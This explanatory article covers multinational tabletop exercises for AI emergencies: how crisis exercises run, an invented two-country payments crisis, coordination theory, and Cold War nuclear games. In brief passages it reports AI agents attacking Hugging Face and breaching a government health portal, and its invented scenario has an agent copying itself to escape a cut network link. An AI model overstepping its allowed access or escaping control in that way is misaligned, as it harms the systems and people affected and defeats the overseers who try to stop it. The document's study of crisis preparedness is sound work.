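# Multinational tabletop exercises and crisis simulations for AI emergencies

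## What a crisis exercise is and who plays in it

A crisis exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency. The people who would manage a real one, or stand-ins, receive an invented scenario, decide how to respond and then review their decisions together. In a tabletop exercise, the simplest form, they do this through guided discussion, without deploying real forces or systems. The practice has military roots. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces its modern form to two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, whose *Kriegsspiel* ("war game") reached the Prussian army in 1824. Health ministries, emergency services and businesses have since adopted the practice.

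An AI emergency is an event that an AI system causes or makes possible and that forces governments to decide within hours or days. Examples include mass misuse of the system and loss of human control over it. Such events are no longer purely hypothetical. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. By late September, Axios reported, Washington had announced a channel with Beijing for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

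The reason to rehearse AI emergencies across borders is the hope that officials who have played through one together will know better what to expect of each other, and whom to call, in a real one. How much an exercise can help depends on how it works and who plays.

### From purpose to after-action report

The World Health Organization's *Simulation Exercise Manual* (WHO, 2017) describes how to run a tabletop exercise from planning to report. Organisers begin with a purpose, which they put into a short concept note with the scope and objectives for the main parties to sign. They hold two or three planning meetings four to eight weeks ahead. Building the exercise takes two to five days. Playing it takes three to eight hours, a third of which is for the debriefing, and the report takes another week. WHO wrote the manual for health emergencies, and an exercise involving several governments presumably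 takes longer to arrange.

The objectives shape the scenario, the storyline of the invented crisis. If the organisers want to know whether a finance ministry can reach its foreign counterpart at night, the scenario needs a night-time event that gives the ministry a reason to call.

Players then take on their own jobs or someone else's. A facilitator leads the discussion without supplying answers, and evaluators record the players' decisions and compare them with the objectives. Larger exercises also need people to play absent organizations, such as a newspaper, a bank or a foreign ministry. The US doctrine for emergency exercises, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), places these people in a "simulation cell". A "ground truth advisor" keeps the story's facts consistent, and "trusted agents" on the planning team know the plot and keep it from the players.

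Players learn about the crisis through injects, which are new pieces of information such as a news report, an intelligence note or a telephone call. Controllers work from a timeline that pairs each inject with the response they expect, and they may hold a few injects in reserve in case the players respond differently. Many exercises group the injects into turns. In each turn, the players receive a situation, decide what to do, and learn what follows. The organisers can jump hours or weeks ahead between turns, so a crisis of several days can fit into an afternoon.

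Somebody has to settle what follows from a decision. Wargamers call this adjudication, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, which is a working guide rather than an official NATO publication, describes four ways of doing it:

- an expert, or a group of them, considers the players' moves and gives a verdict;
- the players argue the likely result out among themselves until they agree;
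- a computer model, or a table drawn from historical or engineering data, supplies the result;
- fixed rules decide, as in a board game.

Whichever method the organisers choose, the players have to find the results believable. This is harder for AI emergencies because there is almost no historical data on, for example, AI agents attacking payment systems. A designer will therefore rely heavily on expert judgement, and the expert's opinion of what AI systems can do becomes a fact in the game. Experts who disagree about those capabilities would produce different games from the same scenario.

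Immediately after play ends, the players discuss what went well and badly in a "hot wash". The controllers and evaluators meet separately to compare their notes. The after-action report draws on both discussions to record what the players did and what the organisers conclude from it (WHO prefers the name "exercise report"). HSEEP pairs it with an improvement plan that lists corrective actions, each with a responsible party and a deadline. The exercise does not work if players fear for their reputations. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that some players refuse to make any decision for fear of making the wrong one, so organisers promise that mistakes will carry no penalty.

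### An invented example in two turns

In this invented case, the fictional countries Avaria and Belmora are rivals whose economies depend on each other. The organisers want to learn what each government needs to see before it calls a computer failure an attack. Each country has a team in its own room: a head of government, ministers of finance, foreign affairs and defence, a central banker and an intelligence chief. The control team sits in a third room.

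Turn one begins at 9 a.m., when card payments fail across Avaria. In a note to Avaria's team, the central bank blames an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. It says the agent has got into the clearing system and is reversing thousands of payments. According to an intelligence note, the agent's commands come from a data centre in Belmora. In another room, Belmora's team learns that the same kind of failure has hit their own country and that the agent runs on a model from an Avarian company. Neither team knows that the other country is in trouble too. Each must decide whether this was an attack and what to do.

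Avaria's team decides that it probably was. It cuts the network link to the data centre and puts its cyber forces on alert. It calls no one, because it expects a culprit would deny everything. Belmora's team doesn't reach a conclusion. It takes its own payment system offline and keeps quiet, because an announcement would show a rival how much damage the failure has done.

The control team works out the consequences. The agent has already copied itself elsewhere, so cutting the link does not stop it. It does cut Belmora's engineers off from the Avarian company that could have helped them read the agent's logs. Belmora's intelligence service notices the alert.

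**Turn two, 3 p.m.** Shops in both countries are turning away customers without cash. Belmora's team learns of the severed link and the Avarian alert, then gets an email from a bank that has found the same agent in its branches in both countries. Avaria's engineers tell their team, with 60 per cent confidence, that the agent seems to belong to a trading firm in a third country and to be following a badly written instruction. Both teams get the same question as before.

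Belmora's defence minister now thinks it was an attack. The finance minister persuades the team to send a message first, proposing that both sides exchange the agent's technical fingerprints and start no cyber operations for 24 hours. Avaria's team spends most of the turn arguing over whether 60 per cent is enough, then accepts the proposal. The facilitator stops play there.

In the hot wash, the debrief right after play, the teams learn that no government had ordered anything and that each team had held part of the evidence. An after-action report could record that Avaria's players had no agreed number to ring, and that a step they considered defensive looked to the players in the other room like preparation for a strike. It could not establish that real governments would behave this way, because the organisers decided what had really happened in the story, and a different player in the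 role of defence minister might have won the argument in turn two.

### Tabletop, wargame, drill and full-scale exercise

Avaria and Belmora were playing a wargame, because what one team did in turn one changed what the other faced in turn two. It would have been a tabletop if the organisers had written both turns beforehand and handed out the second regardless of what the teams did in the first.

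In practice, usage is looser. The UK Ministry of Defence says that no single definition of wargaming is generally accepted, and uses one in which the players' decisions and the course of events affect each other. Wargame Developments' *Wargaming* quotes a stricter definition by the wargame designer Peter Perla, who also requires that no actual forces take part and that the players represent opposing sides. HSEEP classes games, like tabletops, as discussion-based exercises, and allows the consequences of players' moves to be either scripted or open. NATO Allied Command Transformation distinguishes the two by purpose: an exercise generally checks how well people follow their training and plans, while a wargame encourages them to decide independently and see what happens. Readers can therefore learn fairly little from a published game's label, and more from finding out whether the players' choices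 had consequences and who judged them.

Emergency planners call drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises operations-based, because people carry out real tasks instead of discussing them. A drill tests one function. For example, officials in Avaria and Belmora could dial an agreed line at three in the morning and time how long the other side takes to answer. In a functional exercise, crisis staffs work in real time under pressure but usually only simulate the movement of resources. A full-scale exercise comes as close to the real event as the organisers can manage. Several agencies take part, and staff and equipment move to actual sites. *Continuum of Exercises*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, arranges all these forms by the commitment they demand, with full-scale exercises requiring the most.

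Of the exercise forms WHO describes, only the tabletop does not need an existing response plan. This makes it a sensible start for AI emergencies, where two governments may have no common plan to test. However, players only discuss what they would do, which limits what they can learn. They might agree to telephone the other capital, for example, but would need a drill to discover that the number is out of date.

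### Who is at the table

NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that wargames are only as good as their participants, that no two runs turn out the same, and that a game alone cannot predict what is likely to happen. The first warning matters most for multinational exercises, because many games whose scenarios involve several countries have players from only one.

A one-country game is an exercise whose players all come from a single country, even if some of them play foreign governments. It can be very useful to that country. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month British game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel with 42 ships in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with reforms to mobilisation and with joint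 planning with Belgium, though its handbook exists partly to promote wargaming and may favour successes. The British learned mostly about their own shipping. A British officer playing the German side could guess at German thinking, but no German officers were there to learn about the British.

In a joint exercise, officials or experts from two or more governments play together. Some are between allies, who already share plans and secrets and mainly want to find out whether their procedures fit together. NATO's Locked Shields exercises, which simulate cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, are an example. Others include many states with mixed relations. At the G20 health ministers' meeting in Berlin in May 2017, high-level political decision-makers played through a health emergency, and the German Federal Ministry of Health's *5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise Manual* later turned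 the material into a package for others to use. Rivals are the hardest to bring together, because each side has reasons to hide its weak points and to wonder what the other is writing down. But a misread payment failure could do the most harm between rivals.

Players' jobs matter as much as their nationalities. Serving officials know the current procedures and will still be in their jobs if a crisis comes soon, but they may recite policy or avoid saying anything a rival could use. Former officials remember how decisions get made and can talk more freely. Technical experts can say what an AI agent might plausibly do, but may not know whom a minister would call first. In The Conversation, Natalia Zwarts and Ondrej Palicka of the research institute RAND Europe described a game in which players acted as policymakers choosing how strictly to regulate AI in health care. Although the subject is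 complex, the players typically reached a consensus within minutes. Good design may explain this, but people may also agree faster when they will not have to defend the decision in parliament.

Diplomats classify talks by the participants' official status, and the same labels work for exercises. Track 1 is for officials only. Track 2 is for outside experts only, including retired officials. These participants can float ideas because nothing they say is binding. Track 1.5 mixes the two groups, usually with the officials attending in a private capacity.

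### Standing measures and crisis agreements

One purpose of joint exercises could be to build confidence between states. A confidence-building measure is a standing practice, usually voluntary, by which states make their conduct more predictable to each other. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from the Cold War and later: direct lines for nuclear crises, invitations to observe military manoeuvres, and rules for how rival navies behave when they meet. Such measures are easier to negotiate, change or drop than treaties, and they can start small. The paper came out of a workshop held by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group, whose participants listed tabletop exercises among their proposed measures for AI, along with hotlines and the sharing of incident reports. The proposals had not been tested, and none of the named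 authors lists a Chinese or Russian institution as an employer.

A crisis agreement is an understanding that governments reach during an emergency on what each will do or refrain from doing, such as the 24-hour promise between Avaria and Belmora. Reaching one takes hours to weeks, whereas a confidence-building measure may take years to establish and then needs upkeep. Diplomats, military officers, technical staff and even companies can develop a confidence-building measure, but a crisis agreement needs the few people who can commit the state at short notice. It produces specific promises that may lapse once the emergency is over, while a confidence-building measure leaves behind a routine, such as a staffed telephone line or a habit of giving notice.

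Having a hotline does not guarantee that both sides will agree on its purpose. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues cite one researcher's explanation that American officers care most about avoiding escalation, while people in the Chinese system tend to try to avoid blame for mistakes. If that is right, the hotline worked, but the two sides had no shared idea of what a call on it was for.

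## How playing a crisis together could help governments agree

A joint exercise might give two governments what Washington and Beijing seem to have lacked in the balloon crisis, a common idea of what a hotline call is for. The argument that it would has four premises:

- Playing a crisis together changes what each side expects the other to do.
- It gives officials on each side someone to call on the other.
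- The expectations and the contacts last until a real crisis.
- In that crisis, they make an agreement faster or more likely.

Better expectations or new contacts could help governments agree, even if an exercise produced only one of them. But neither helps if it has faded by the time of the crisis, or if the governments would have agreed just as quickly without it.

Shoker and colleagues make most of this case for AI in the proceedings of their 2023 workshop. They expect states that play together to learn each other's emergency procedures, and competitors to better understand each other's intentions. They also think exercises could support hotlines by informing both sides about the risks and reassuring them that such measures need not weaken their security. These hopes are reasonable, but Shoker and colleagues cite no studies of past exercises to support them.

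### What each side expects of the other

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published 1960) explained how people can coordinate without talking. If a couple lose each other in a department store and have not agreed where to meet, each has to guess where the other will go while the other does the same. If the store has exactly one lost-and-found desk, they may both go there. Schelling called such an option a focal point, which people choose because they expect others to expect them to choose it.

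He tried problems like this on small, informal samples. In one problem, two players chose heads or tails without talking, and won nothing unless they matched. If both chose heads, player A would get $3 and player B $2. If both chose tails, the amounts would be reversed. Even so, 15 of the 22 people in B's position chose heads, giving up the chance of an extra dollar because heads looked like the easier match.

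Precedent can also create a focal point, and Schelling thought that people with practice at this kind of game might always find one. An exercise could provide both the precedent and the practice. Suppose real ministers had played the Avarian and Belmoran teams in the invented payments crisis. If a real payments failure happened a year later, the deal from turn two, with its 24-hour pause in cyber operations, would be the obvious thing to propose.

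Schelling argued that tacit limits work best when they differ in kind from the alternatives. "No gas" was a workable limit in the Second World War, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. By the same reasoning, two governments could agree on "no cyber operations" more easily than on "only proportionate ones". In land wars, armies can also stop at rivers and coastlines. AI emergencies have few such obvious stopping points, so one that governments have rehearsed together may be more useful.

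However, governments may be able to find focal points without playing a crisis together. The economist Robert Sugden suggested to the American Economic Association that the superpowers may have had a tacit agreement to give way in each other's spheres of influence. Such an agreement could explain why the United States did nothing when Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956, and why the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962.

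Both sides also have to know that they share the expectation. If Avaria knows that Belmora would accept a 24-hour pause, Belmora must know that Avaria knows, and so on. Psychologists and economists call this common knowledge. Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and colleagues tested its effect in an online game, which the Harvard Gazette described in *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). Players were butchers and bakers who could each earn a safe sum alone, or more if both took the risk of making hot dogs together. About 15 per cent tried to work together when they knew they could earn more that way but not what their partner knew. The figure rose to about 50 per cent when they also knew that their partner knew, and to 85 per cent when a loudspeaker told both players at once, making the information common knowledge.

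People mostly infer common knowledge from events they witness together. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed participants videos of scenes such as two security guards seeing a coffee spill. When the guards saw it in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants accepted that each knew that the other knew, to almost any depth. When each guard watched from hiding, 17.5 per cent wrongly accepted this. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such mistakes help explain strategic miscalculations.

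The percentages from these experiments will not carry over to ministers in a crisis, but the results do suggest that the joint debrief is the most valuable hour of an exercise, because each team can see what the other is learning. They can't see this while they sit in separate rooms, and two governments that played the same scenario at home and swapped reports would miss much of the effect. Even a good debrief creates common knowledge only among the people present. A head of government who stayed at home would need a briefing, and the other side would need to know about it.

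### How far expectations have to move

Suppose Avaria and Belmora can each hold back or retaliate with a cyberattack on the other. The numbers below are their scores for each outcome, with Avaria's first.

| | Belmora holds back | Belmora retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Avaria holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Avaria retaliates | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each government would most like both to hold back and least like to hold back alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

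Let *p* be the probability Avaria assigns to Belmora holding back. If Avaria holds back, it scores 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 4*p*. If it retaliates, it scores 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back has the higher average when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3.

At a probability of 0.5, holding back is worth 2 and retaliating is worth 2.5, so Avaria retaliates. If an exercise raises the probability to 0.8 and nothing else changes, holding back is worth 3.2 and retaliating is worth 2.8, so Avaria holds back. Avaria would still retaliate after a larger rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

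Belmora is making the same calculation, so each government also has to estimate the other's estimate. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the economist Roger Myerson discusses a game with slightly different scores and the same two-thirds threshold. He describes players stuck in mutual aggression as having a bad relationship, which they can escape only through leadership or coordination.

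The scores here are invented, and the threshold depends on them. Better defences can reduce how much trust a government needs before it holds back. If Avaria had a backup payment system, holding back alone might score 1 instead of 0, and a probability of just over one half would be enough.

An exercise can also do harm by lowering the governments' estimates. Suppose both start at 0.8 and would hold back. In turn one, Belmora's team interprets Avaria's unannounced cyber alert as a hostile reflex and lowers its estimate to 0.5, so Belmora would now retaliate. Avaria's players know what the Belmorans saw, so they lower their own estimate and would retaliate too. Each country scores 2 instead of 4, even though everyone played honestly.

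The reflex might be a product of the game's design rather than a sign of how the players would act in a real crisis. In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND, an American research institute, built separate Cold War games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. The main difference was that the social scientists' game was realistic enough to engage the players' emotions. A foreign observer would have drawn very different conclusions from the two games about how Americans behave.

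If the reflex is real, discovering it in an exercise is better than discovering it in a crisis, but only if somebody then acts on it. Avaria could require its duty officer to call Belmora whenever its forces go on alert, then show in a second exercise that its staff follow the rule. Without a second exercise, both sides may keep the lower estimate.

### Whether contacts last

Officials who meet in an exercise may change jobs before a crisis comes. If a third of posts change hands each year, independently of one another, each official has a 2/3 chance of still being in post after a year, and the chance that both members of a pair remain is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44 per cent. After two years it is 20 per cent. The one-third is an assumption, and real rates will differ between ministries, but at anything like that rate a friendship from one exercise is a poor basis for handling a crisis two years later.

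More contacts help, particularly if all the participants get to know each other. If five officials from each side take part and each gets to know only their opposite number, the chance that at least one pair is still in post after two years is 67 per cent. If all ten get to know each other, only one person on each side has to remain, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Both figures are too high if several officials leave together, as when a new government replaces its ministers and their advisers. This is a reason to include career officials. The remaining contact may also be the wrong one for the crisis, such as a central banker when the other government needs to reach the intelligence chief.

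Governments can also assign contacts to posts rather than to individuals. Each new holder of a post would get a written handover and call their counterpart in the first week, and an annual exercise would keep counterparts personally acquainted. Schelling wanted rivals to settle who would send and receive messages, on what authority, and who would take over from them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) similarly recommends that an individual government choose a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance and audit the networks of AI companies, vendors and allied regulators that would take part in the response.

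Expectations about procedures can outlast the players. If Belmora learns that two Avarian ministers must approve any cyberattack, that remains true after both ministers have left, whereas knowing that Avaria's finance minister is cautious stops being useful when he goes. Expectations about AI also go out of date as the technology changes, because a response that suited an agent reversing payments may not suit the systems of two years later.

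### Whether they speed an agreement

Schelling warned that twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact might spoil the chance of keeping a nuclear war limited. A similar delay could matter in an AI emergency, because an AI agent that copies itself could do a lot in that time.

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were establishing a direct channel for AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. A joint exercise could present both teams with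 borderline incidents and show where their thresholds differ.

Governments can make contacts after a crisis has begun. *Capability-Based Planning* cites research by Chatham House, a British think tank, on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. In all three, the response networks formed during the crisis. This could be a reason to build these networks earlier next time, but it also means that governments can manage without prior contacts when they have time. Advance contacts should matter most in emergencies that unfold within hours.

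A contact is not much use to a government that does not want to call. In turn one, Avaria's team called nobody because it expected that whoever was responsible would deny everything. A tested number would not have changed that, but the team might have called if it had expected a different response from Belmora.

An agreement reached quickly can also be wrong. Schelling stressed that focal points are somewhat arbitrary and need not be fair. Avaria and Belmora rehearsed a 24-hour pause in a scenario where no government was guilty. If they agreed to the same pause after one of them had launched an attack, the attacker would gain an extra day.

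### Bluffing, hiding and spying

The argument so far has assumed that players show how they would really behave, but rivals have reasons not to. In the assurance game, Belmora does better if Avaria holds back, whatever Belmora plans to do. It scores 4 instead of 0 if it holds back too, and 3 instead of 2 if it retaliates. Belmora would therefore promise restraint in either case, so Avaria should learn little from the promise.

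The real situation may also be worse than an assurance game. In a prisoners' dilemma, each side gains most by attacking an opponent who holds back, and Myerson notes that suggestions of friendship then cannot be trusted. Mutual understanding does not remove the temptation to attack, but a continuing relationship can. In Myerson's example, two players face a prisoners' dilemma and then an assurance game. A player who attacks in the first game gains 2 points but turns the second game hostile and loses 3, so both can stay friendly throughout. A single exercise does not create such a relationship, although a long series might contribute to one.

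Details such as which ministry signs an order and how long the night desk takes to answer are harder to fake than a promise, because a team would struggle to invent them and repeat them over several exercises. Organisers can build the scenario around such details and then check a few of them with a drill.

Shoker and colleagues point out that where trust is low even a simulation can be hard to organise, and that rivals may exaggerate or understate what their AI models can do. Other players will tell the truth but leave out their weak points. Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, writes that the openness that builds confidence may also expose vulnerabilities, or seem to, and raise fears of espionage. He was replying to Melanie Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings Institution publication by members of an American-Chinese Track 2 dialogue.

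An invented scenario reduces this problem, since nobody has to explain how their own payment system works. *Capability-Based Planning* gives similar reasons for making its register of gaps in government preparedness public. It argues that its scenarios come from published sources, that it describes government functions instead of ways to attack them, and that an adversary could infer the gaps anyway. It adds that secrecy rules don't prevent allies from exchanging the scenarios, which contain no intelligence.

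A live exercise with a rival reveals more than a document does. Belmora's players would learn that Avaria's ministers spent most of a turn arguing over whether 60 per cent confidence was enough. They might conclude that an attack with muddled evidence would delay a response by several hours. Retired officials could play instead of the ministers and reveal less, but Belmora would also learn less about the government it might have to deal with.

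A rival may refuse to play at all. Schelling saw a tactical reason to refuse, which is that one side may feel freer to start a war if both believe they could keep it limited. He compared this to a passenger in a plane who avoids discussing where to meet after a parachute jump so that the pilot will fly carefully. Similarly, a government that trusts its arrangements for an AI crisis might let its companies take more risks.

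Schelling argued that if one side refuses to take part, the other can make a proposal alone. If one passenger says he would head for the highest hill, the other will probably go there too, even if he thinks the idea is stupid. In one of Schelling's tests, players had to pick the same letter from a list of five, and one of them proposed a letter before the organiser cut off communication. Eight of the nine recipients chose the proposed letter. A government whose rival will not play could therefore run the game alone and publish the first steps it would propose in a real crisis.

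### Where the two purposes pull apart

Governments need different exercises for building confidence over years than for reaching an agreement within hours. Writing about military AI, Sisson distinguishes governance regimes, which aim to make AI crises less likely, from preparedness regimes, which aim to reduce their consequences. She places confidence-building measures under governance, but by her definitions, rehearsing a crisis agreement would come under preparedness.

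To build confidence, Avaria and Belmora would want to play regularly, keep little secret and invite others, including the third country whose trading firm ran the agent. Deputies and outside experts could fill most of the seats. To prepare for a crisis, they would want the finance ministers themselves to take part, using the real procedure for approving a cyber operation. Few governments would let a large group watch that, and ministers are hard to recruit. Anderson (2022) complains in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* that most civilian leaders in American national security rarely or never take part in strategic simulations because they are always too busy.

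Few countries have existing arrangements that joint exercises could build on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information. Only seven had relatively stable arrangements for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises, which the report counts as a single item. Fourteen had stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and standards work.

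Governments can build confidence first and rehearse emergencies later if AI advances slowly, but they may have to choose between the two if it advances quickly. The case for choosing crisis readiness is that confidence-building measures can take years and the emergencies have already started. VOA reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Governments can test a new communication channel within weeks, and they can agree on whom to call before they agree on how to regulate AI. Staff turnover is another reason to prioritize readiness, since contacts made in an exercise become less useful as officials change jobs.

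Rapid AI progress is also a reason to build confidence between governments. A procedure rehearsed for this year's agents may not fit next year's, but a habit of consulting would still be useful. There may be a series of emergencies, and a government that expects to need the same counterpart again has more reason to keep its word. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Rivals may have to start by building trust anyway, because governments without it are unlikely to show each other their real procedures. Xiao Qian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings publication, considers rebuilding basic trust the only viable path.

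Whether exercises should build trust or readiness first depends on how soon the first grave emergency comes and on whether rivals will rehearse anything real before they trust each other. Allies already share plans, so they can start with readiness. For rivals, the incident channel seems the best place to start, because testing it involves real staff and a real procedure but reveals little more than how quickly someone answers and what they are allowed to say.

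One exercise could serve both purposes if the organisers split it into two parts. Deputies and experts from Avaria and Belmora would first play the payment failure together, then publish the scenario and the first steps that both sides favoured. Sun Chenghao, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings publication, recommends joint crisis simulations to increase transparency and reduce suspicion. Each delegation would then take the scenario home for a closed session with its own ministers and real procedures, while duty officers in the two capitals passed messages over the actual incident channel.

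The drawback is that neither government would see how the other's ministers reached their decisions, which is what each most needs to predict in the assurance game. The governments could partly make up for this by sharing a few results, such as how long their ministers took to approve a pause and what evidence they asked for first.

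## Nuclear crisis games and what came of them

An exercise matters only if officials use something from it in their real work. Nuclear crisis games are good cases for checking this, because archives have released some of the records and the players have had decades to talk about them.

Nuclear crisis games owe a lot to RAND. Its mathematicians designed a version of the Cold War game that failed because they could not turn human behaviour into usable numbers. Its social scientists' version did much better, and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* recounts that universities and the State Department adopted it as a model. By 1961 American officials were playing such games during a real crisis.

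In three of the four games below, rivals never sat at the same table.

| Game | Who played | Rivals present? |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin crisis games, 1961 | US officials, some of them as the Soviet side | No |
| Game on crisis stages, early 1960s | Americans, British, French and Germans | No, only allies |
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | Several hundred Americans, some of them as the Soviet side | No |
| Nuclear Security Summit scenario, 2014 | National leaders, including Barack Obama and Xi Jinping | Yes |

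### The Berlin games of 1961

The Berlin Wall went up in August 1961. On 22 August Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, sent colleagues a memorandum, *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (1961). He wanted about twelve senior people from the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA to spend a long weekend outside Washington. His candidates included Kennedy's national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, and Henry Kissinger. Nitze thought a leak could do great damage, so he gave the weekend a cover title, "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning".

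Four of the Americans would play the Soviet Union as the Red team and four would play the United States as Blue. The scenario began with a military step that was imminent or already under way. Red and Blue each wrote a strategy, which had to include their immediate moves, the replies they expected and what they would do after each reply. A control team projected both strategies forward, added the actions of other countries, and gave Red and Blue separate accounts of the result, since their intelligence would differ. After four sessions, the teams exchanged all their papers. All three teams judged the likely outcome separately, then discussed the experience together.

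Under Nitze's plan, the teams were to devise the best strategies they could, without trying to predict or imitate real Soviet or American behaviour. This is a good way to generate options, but Blue's players would not learn what Moscow was likely to do. Nitze also warned that a single game could not prove much, and wanted the players to agree not to take its course of events too seriously.

The Hoover Institution's archive entry *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) lists a four-move game on 8–11 September and another at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the institution's wargaming programme, says play ended close to the status quo, with some conventional fighting and no nuclear war. Both teams thought they had won.

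A participant in several games of the early 1960s told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that it was hard to get players to escalate. The control team tried to provoke Red and Blue by feeding them false information about each other, but this rarely worked. The participant attributed this to the caution of senior American officials, who assumed that Soviet leaders were equally cautious. Speed often mattered more than size, since a platoon might be enough in the first 24 hours but a company would be needed after that. The games are better evidence about American officials than about Soviet ones, because Americans played both sides.

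The same participant remembered a game that Americans, British, French and Germans played together. It tested the effect of an agreement that a crisis would pass through three stages, with decisions settled in advance for each. After two and a half days, everybody agreed that the procedure had mainly led them to argue about which stage they were in instead of what to do next.

This quarrel was between allies who had agreed on a plan. The United States and China could easily have the same quarrel over the threshold for reporting an AI incident, because a government that does not want to act can always claim the threshold has not been reached.

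### Whether the games led to the hotline

People sometimes credit the Berlin games with helping to create the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963. If they are right, games played only by Americans helped produce a lasting arrangement between rivals, and governments would have much less need to include their rivals in such exercises.

There is some basis for the claim. Nitze's plan stressed how hard it is to convey intentions through actions and to interpret the other side's, so the players may well have come away wanting a direct line. According to Schneider, players later said the experience had been influential, and they applied its lessons directly in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Bundy and Acheson, who were both on Nitze's list, did advise Kennedy in that crisis. But learning how to handle a crisis is different from proposing a hotline, and the lessons in the WGBH interview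 are about speed and caution.

The idea of a hotline was also older than the games. Moscow had proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. Schelling suggested a hotline in 1958, according to the communications blog Electrospaces (2012). He credited a novel, *Red Alert*, with making the superpowers more aware of the benefits of direct communication, according to *High-Stakes Hotline*, an article in the local newspaper 27 East. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, pressed Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev in person to adopt the idea, but officials in both countries objected. Schelling wanted a hotline three years before the Berlin games, so his support for one afterwards cannot count as an effect of them.

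The missile crisis explains the timing far better. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to bargain through diplomatic channels that sometimes delayed a message by many hours. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) retells a story from the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, whose embassy gave its telegrams to a messenger and could only pray that he would not stop to chat with a girl.

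According to Miller (2020) in *Nuclear Hotlines*, the idea of a direct link between the United States and the Soviet Union had made no progress since 1958. The United States proposed one on 12 December 1962, two months after the missile crisis. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed on 20 June, and the teletype machines were running by 30 August, less than nine months after the proposal. *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* also credits the missile crisis for the hotline, together with Gorkin's three-year campaign.

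The games may still have helped a few officials see quickly why a direct line was needed. To show this, a historian would need something like a memorandum, written between the games and the missile crisis, in which a player recommends a direct line because of what happened in a game. Without such a document, the claim is a guess, and the hotline would very probably have come anyway.

Even with the hotline in place, it was unclear what using it signified. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged twenty messages while working towards a ceasefire. Miller points out that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used the line to threaten military action, and that President Johnson responded by moving a fleet closer to Syria. In 1971 the two countries signed an agreement on nuclear accidents that specified some occasions for using the hotline. Ruhl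 proposes a similar agreement on AI incidents for the United States and China.

### Proud Prophet, 1983

Schelling wanted to run a superpower crisis exercise during the Kennedy presidency, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, opposed it. In 1981 a later defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was more willing. The result was Proud Prophet, a top-secret American game that began on 13 June 1983 and was played around the clock for twelve days spread over seven weeks. The players came from the armed forces, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies.

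War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article from the US Army War College, reconstructs the game largely from the accounts of two insiders, Phillip Karber, who helped create it, and Paul Bracken, who chronicled it. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final decisions secretly, through stand-ins, because Weinberger feared that people would play differently if they knew he was involved. Schelling directed the control team.

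The game opened with a biological attack on Bonn, which NATO needed four days to trace. Soviet forces and their allies then attacked along the West German border and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet side responded with similar weapons and the front stabilised, but both sides then hit ports and bridges across Europe with larger weapons. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Strategic strikes on military targets followed. Weinberger finally ordered the all-out attack that NATO doctrine prescribed, and half a billion people died in the scenario.

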